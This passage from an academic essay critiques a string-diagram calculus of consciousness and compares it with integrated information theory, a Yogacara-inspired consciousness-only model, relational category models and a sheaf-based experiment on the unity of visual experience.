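The repair would also leave the hardest part of the combination problem unsolved. Any process theory allows two diagrams side by side with no wire between them, which is presumably how one would draw the experiences of two people who never meet. When one person sees a colour and hears a noise, the two parts of the experience must be connected. The rules do not determine which of these cases applies, so whoever draws the diagram has to decide where the wires go, and thereby assumes what a solution to the combination problem should explain.

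### How much the labels contribute

The same equations hold for qubits, and those that respect parity also hold for fermions. For fermions, Equation 10 describes a branching process moving past another particle's wire, and nobody would conclude from this that electrons have personal experiences. Signorelli and colleagues count the shared structure as an advantage because it links their theory to physics without assuming that everything is physical. The objection is that only the words "qualitative", "subjective" and "distinction" connect the derivations to consciousness, and the mathematics would be the same without them.

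The same equation can legitimately describe different systems, such as a weight on a spring and a current in a simple circuit. Physicists and engineers can justify where each quantity goes in the equation because they can measure the spring's stiffness and the circuit's capacitance. Signorelli and colleagues offer no comparable way to find the r of an experience, or to tell a triangle from a white node in somebody's mental life. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* lists, among the benefits of formalising experience, that predictions carry over between domains with the same structural form, but someone must first show that the domains share that form.

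Other research on the structure of experience has the same gap. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, found that research on spaces and structures of experience lacked an explicit definition of such a structure. They proposed one intended to link the formal entities to concrete experience. Without a link of this kind, a correct derivation in the calculus shows only what holds of the diagrams.

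Signorelli and colleagues call their approach a provisional proof of concept, and they expect later versions to take their axioms from detailed studies of how people describe their experience. This is a fair defence of the method, but a weaker defence of the claim that they recovered privacy and unity "from first principles", because even a proof of concept needs valid derivations.

Five years later, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) offered a more ambitious defence in *We need to explain subjective experience*. They argue that some good explanations cite no mechanism. A mathematical explanation, in their view, shows that a fact had to be so, with a necessity stronger than any cause provides. Their examples include the no-go theorems of physics, which prove that something cannot happen, and Leonhard Euler's solution to the Königsberg bridge problem. They add the diagrammatic argument about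 personal experience to these examples, calling it a "toy" proof. They state it in the qualified form, in which an external experience can't become internal without distinctions that would modify it.

The Königsberg case shows what the toy proof would need. The town had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and people wondered whether a walk could cross every bridge exactly once. A walker who enters an area by one bridge must leave it by another, so every area except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four areas had an odd number, so no such walk exists. The argument covers every possible route, and anyone could check its starting point by counting the bridges.

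To hold, Proposition 1 would need a property that no permitted rewriting can change and that keeps subjective processes on their own side of the boundary. In fact, parity determines what can cross the boundary, and it lets the triangle through but stops the white node that copies a quality.

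## How the calculus compares with integrated information theory and other formal theories

Comparing the calculus with other formal theories helps to show whether the gaps in its derivations of privacy and unity are peculiar to it or would affect any attempt to describe experience mathematically. These other theories differ in what they take as basic, how they define unity, whether they assign experiences to physical systems, and what data could count against them. The most developed is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Like the calculus, it starts from axioms about experience.

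### From axioms to a physical system

The current version, IIT 4.0, has six axioms, which Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, list with clarifications:

- Existence: the experience exists.
- Intrinsicality: it exists for itself.
- Information: it is this specific experience, which rules out others.
- Integration: it is one whole, and does not reduce to separate experiences.
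- Exclusion: it has definite limits, so no version with more or less content exists alongside it.
- Composition: it has distinguishable parts and relations that bind them.

Barrett and colleagues concede that exclusion is not obvious from introspection, though they find it reasonable.

The second step turns the axioms into postulates, which are requirements on any physical system that supports an experience. In IIT, existing physically means having cause-effect power, the ability to affect and be affected. The integration postulate requires the present state of the whole system to carry information about its past and future that its parts do not carry separately. Under the exclusion postulate, if one group of neurons is more integrated than every group that overlaps with it, that group has an experience and the overlapping groups have none, even if they are only slightly larger or smaller.

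The third step in IIT is to describe what the experience is like. This involves calculating, for every pair of parts in the selected system, how the current state of one constrains the past and future states of the other. These constraints form the cause-effect structure, and each property of the experience should correspond to a property of that structure. For example, IIT's proponents associate a grid of connected units with the experience of space, because connected patches of the grid overlap the way regions of a visual scene do. They associate a one-way chain of units with the feeling that time flows. Nobody has used the 2021 calculus to give a comparably detailed account of any particular content of experience.

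### Phi and the least damaging cut

IIT measures integration with a family of quantities called phi. Kleiner and Tull (2020), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, reduced them to one formula:

φ(e) = the smallest value of d(e, e_z) over all cuts z

Here e describes the whole, e_z describes it after the cut z, and d measures the distance between the two. φ is the distance for the cut that changes the description least. Capital Φ, the amount of consciousness, is the sum of the integrated information in the whole cause-effect structure.

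A small example, which leaves out most of the full algorithm, has two switches that are both on. A cut replaces the link from one switch to the other with a coin toss. The distance between the forecasts with and without the cut is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by the number of switches changed by the move.

| What each switch does next | Forecast before the cut | Forecast after cutting the link from first to second | φ |
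|---|---|---|---|
| Copies itself | both on | both on | 0 |
| Copies the other, correctly three times in four | each on with probability 3/4 | first on with probability 3/4, second with 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always copies the other | both on | first on, second on with probability 1/2 | 1/2 |

Cutting the opposite link gives the same values.

If only identical descriptions have distance zero, φ is zero exactly when some cut changes nothing. Definition 2 of the 2021 paper uses a similar test, by which a process lacks unity when it equals a disconnected diagram. The two approaches agree about the swap (last row) and about two bare wires side by side (first row). Under IIT, the swap counts as one whole, although its wires never touch, because each switch's future depends on the other switch. This reasoning requires knowing which input and output belong to the same switch. The physical system that IIT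 starts with provides that information, whereas a diagram only has wires in a certain order.

The main difference is that IIT measures how integrated a system is, while the calculus only distinguishes states that have unity from those that don't. For example, the state 00 + r·11 has unity for every r except 0, even at r = 0.001, where it is almost the separable state 00. Its distance from the nearest separable state, which is r for r between 0 and 1, could serve as a measure of degree. But the calculus allows parameters from any commutative ring, and a ring need not come with a notion of size that could define such a distance.

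### IIT drawn as a process theory

IIT is concerned with physical systems, but it can also be written in string diagrams. Tull and Kleiner (2020) did this in *Integrated Information in Process Theories*, using a system S, a process T that carries S forward one step in time, and a set of decompositions. A decomposition is a reversible way of rewriting S as two systems side by side, A ⊗ A′. They also needed a state of pure noise and an effect that discards a wire.

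With these pieces one can draw an effect repertoire, which describes how one part of the system, M, constrains the next state of another part, P:

1. Put M in its current state and feed noise into the rest of the system.
2. Run T.
3. Discard every output except P.

The remaining state is the forecast for P given M alone. To get the simplest cause repertoire, one runs T backwards and rescales the result, which gives the probable previous state of P. To measure integration, one splits M and P into two parts each, computes a repertoire for each pair of parts, and places the results side by side. The smallest distance between the original repertoire and any such split version is φ.

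If T is a classical probabilistic process, the construction essentially gives IIT 3.0, the 2014 version. If T is a quantum process, it gives a quantum version that Paolo Zanardi and colleagues had already proposed. The diagrams can therefore express both a theory of physical substrates and a theory that mentions no substrate, and their success in expressing one theory doesn't support the other.

The calculus and IIT also share some algebra. IIT 3.0 copies the states of its elements and compares the copies, and these two operations form a commutative Frobenius algebra. On a single bit, the copying operation is the calculus's white node with r = 1. Tull and Kleiner use it to keep track of physical elements, while Signorelli, Wang and Coecke call it a quality.

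Kleiner and Tull's formulation also maps each physical system to a space of possible experiences, and each state of the system to one experience in that space. The calculus has no such map. The space needs only an intensity for each experience, a distance between experiences and a way of rescaling them. Tull and Kleiner hoped to turn the map into a functor, but they noted that IIT's algorithm must first be repaired, because it relies on a unique best choice of P that may not exist. Prentner (2024), in *Category theory in consciousness science*, suggests that categorical methods could extend to artificial intelligence research, but without a map from physical systems to experiences, the calculus cannot be used to determine whether a machine is conscious.

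### The case against IIT

Signorelli and his co-authors have raised two main objections to IIT. In *A Compositional Model of Consciousness Based on Consciousness-Only*, Signorelli, Wang and Khan make the first, which is that IIT's smallest elements are gates without consciousness, so consciousness has to emerge from the right combination of them. In their own models the generators already stand for experiences, so experience never has to come from something that lacks it.

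The objection is right about elements inside a larger conscious system, because under IIT's exclusion postulate they have no experiences of their own. It describes IIT's view of matter in general less accurately. According to Barrett and colleagues, IIT implies that conscious systems fill space without gaps, most of them with almost no content, so every piece of matter contributes to some experience. Starting with conscious generators doesn't guarantee a unified result, since two generators side by side with no wire between them are not unified.

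The second objection is that IIT explains experience in the wrong direction. IIT's proponents hold that experience exists in the fullest sense and that we know it directly, whereas we infer physical things from within experience. Yet they explain experience by the cause-effect structure of a physical system. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner argue that this explains what IIT calls primary by what it calls secondary, like explaining the height of a flagpole by the length of its shadow. Scientific identities usually explain the less fundamental by the more fundamental. Identifying water with H₂O, for example, explained the familiar liquid and showed what it fundamentally is.

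Their other example is a pair of networks that control where an eye looks. Both do the job equally well, but according to IIT only the grid-like one has a visual experience. Each network's physical properties fully explain its behaviour, so experience, which is supposedly primary, adds nothing to the explanation of what the grid does.

IIT's proponents treat the identity between experience and cause-effect structure mainly as a tool for explanation. In a passage that Signorelli, Cea and Prentner quote, Larissa Albantakis and colleagues call introspection a starting point that "can only go so far". Albantakis and colleagues want to move back and forth between the physical substrate, which researchers can examine in detail, and experience, which introspection describes only crudely. This is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't answer the objection, because better evidence about the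 substrate does not make the substrate more fundamental. The objection does not affect IIT's predictions, however, and a doctor could use a reliable physical measure without deciding what is fundamental.

Signorelli, Cea and Prentner would prefer IIT to show how the structure of spatial experience requires a grid-like network. The 2021 calculus cannot do this either, because it doesn't specify any networks. They also criticize IIT for basing its axioms on the introspection of a few theorists, and recommend interviewing many people and looking for what their experiences have in common. The same criticism applies to the calculus, whose rules came from quantum theory.

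### Where IIT stands in 2026

Barrett and colleagues, who see merit in IIT, identify a more basic problem, which is that Φ has no defined value for a brain. The algorithm needs the probability of the next state given only the present one. Suppose a lamp alternates between two seconds on and two seconds off, and somebody checks it once a second. If it is on now, whether it will be on at the next check depends on whether it was on at the previous one. A brain's next state also depends on earlier states at the levels of detail that modellers typically use. IIT has to compare all possible levels of detail, so one such level is enough to leave Φ undefined. Researchers have run the algorithm only on toy networks, never on a realistic model of a physical system.

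Experimenters measure proxies for Φ. To calculate the most successful one, the perturbational complexity index, they stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and clinicians use it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues insist that it does not approximate Φ, because nobody can put a limit on the difference between the two. Such proxies reflect at most two of the six axioms, and the results arguably fit other theories of consciousness too.

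Experiments can test parts of IIT even though Φ remains undefined. The COGITATE consortium tested the theory's predictions about where in the brain consciousness arises and which patterns of connectivity accompany it, without measuring integrated information. Another consortium, INTREPID, is testing IIT's central claim that silent neurons can contribute to an experience because they could have fired. If the claim is right, disabling those neurons should change the experience, so INTREPID is comparing neurons that happen to be silent with neurons that experimenters have disabled.

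IIT also faces awkward cases because it assigns experiences to physical systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that the Φ of a grid of inactive logic gates can be made as high as one likes by enlarging the grid. Barrett and colleagues reply that the grid would experience only an empty, unchanging space, which they consider a minimal form of consciousness. Critics may still find that hard to accept, but it is a definite claim they can reject. The calculus avoids such cases because it makes no claim about grids or brains.

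### The consciousness-only model

Signorelli, Wang and Khan's model connects experience with physics. They took its structure from Yogacara, a Buddhist school which holds that nothing exists outside the consciousness of sentient beings. Yogacara distinguishes eight kinds of consciousness: five for the senses, a mental one, a "thought-centre" called manas, and a storehouse called alaya, from which the others arise. The model covers only alaya, which, like the other kinds, has a perceived side and a perceiving side.

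The model's diagrams come from a generalised ZX-calculus, in which wires can carry systems with any finite number of basic states. The calculus adds a labelled triangle to the usual generators and takes its parameters from a commutative semiring, a number system that may lack subtraction. The semiring may therefore have no −1, which a signed crossing requires. The model has only the ordinary swap, so it has no boundary on which to base an argument for privacy.

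The perceived side of alaya is the physical world, which Signorelli, Wang and Khan represent by finite-dimensional Hilbert spaces, the spaces in which quantum theory describes the states of systems. The perceiving side is a functor from the diagrams to those spaces. They build it by turning the parameters into complex numbers and then reading each diagram as a matrix. This slightly modifies the interpretation they had just used to check that their rules are sound. They had said that the earlier interpretation does not give the diagrams' meaning as conscious processes, yet they use the same kind of map here to represent perception and offer no new evidence for doing so.

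Unity in this model results from composing processes in sequence or in parallel. This is a weaker requirement than Definition 2, since parallel processes need no wire between them. The functor does not identify the experience of a given brain, because it maps diagrams to physics and Signorelli, Wang and Coecke do not specify which Hilbert spaces make up a body. Recovering standard quantum mechanics, with its equation for change over time, would be a real test, but they acknowledge that they have not done so. Finding Hilbert spaces is not a real test, because the calculus was designed for quantum theory.

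Donald Hoffman's theory of conscious agents has a similar ambition. It takes interacting agents as basic and tries to derive physics from them. In a 2023 version that Signorelli, Cea and Prentner cite, particles arise from the dynamics of agents outside space and time. A failure to recover known physics would count against the theory, and Signorelli, Wang and Khan doubt that its current versions can recover the whole objective world.

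### Models closer to people's judgements

Tsuchiya and Saigo (2021), in *A relational approach to consciousness*, take the relations between experiences as basic. They propose two small categories, each made up of objects and arrows between them. In the category of levels, the objects are states such as deep sleep and full wakefulness, and an arrow means "is higher than or equal to". Some pairs, such as vivid dreaming and drowsy waking, may have no arrow between them, so the levels need not form a single scale. In the category of contents, the objects are experiences such as the reds of a sunset, a crayon and a glass of wine, and an arrow means "is nearly indistinguishable from".

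This approach is based on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory which implies that two objects are equivalent if they have the same relations to everything else in their category. A researcher could therefore characterise a colour experience by its relations to other experiences, without first defining it. The simple category of contents has a flaw, however, because its arrows must compose. If each shade in a long series from red to orange is nearly indistinguishable from the next, then red must be nearly indistinguishable from orange. Tsuchiya and Saigo point to a version with degrees of similarity for this case, and call their two categories toy examples. Neither category defines unity or assigns experiences to physical systems.

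Still, their arrows correspond to judgements that people can make, which brings them closer to meeting a test from Kleiner and Ludwig. Under that test, a structure belongs to experience only if some aspect of experience changes exactly when the structure is not preserved. Replacing the red crayon with a green one changes both the experience and the arrows. The parameter r has no such counterpart in experience.

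The sheaf model in *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* uses judgements of how different experiences look to study the unity of consciousness. A sheaf is a mathematical structure that joins local data into a whole when the data agree where they overlap. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues divide the visual field into left and right halves that share the vertical line through the point where the person is looking. On each trial of their proposed experiment, a participant sees a striped pattern in each half, for instance upright on the left and tilted by 30 degrees on the right. Participants judge how different the trials look while attending to the whole field, one half or the shared line.

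Each condition yields a table of dissimilarities. The tables for the two halves both imply something about the shared line, and if they agree there, they can be glued into a table for the whole field. Splitting that table again should give back the originals. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues treat agreement in the overlap as the formal condition for the two halves to bind into one experience. They can also measure disagreement with a number, the consistency radius, so their test is graded, like IIT's. A large radius would count against the proposed structure.

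They criticise models of the inner structure of experience as "largely theoretical" and not directly connected to phenomenological data, including models that derive the privacy of experience from qualitative processes. Their reference list includes Signorelli, Wang and Coecke's 2021 paper, which fits that description. Their own experiment is still a sketch, although they cite evidence that the visual system keeps the two halves aligned at the shared line. Agreement may also be too weak a condition, because if one person judged the left half and another the right, their tables could match along the line without anyone having the combined experience.

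In binocular rivalry, the two eyes receive very different images and perception alternates between them. Lee-Youngzie and colleagues expect the data from the two eyes to fail the sheaf model's gluing condition, so successful gluing would count against their account. The calculus allows either a connected or a disconnected drawing of the two images, so neither result would count against it.
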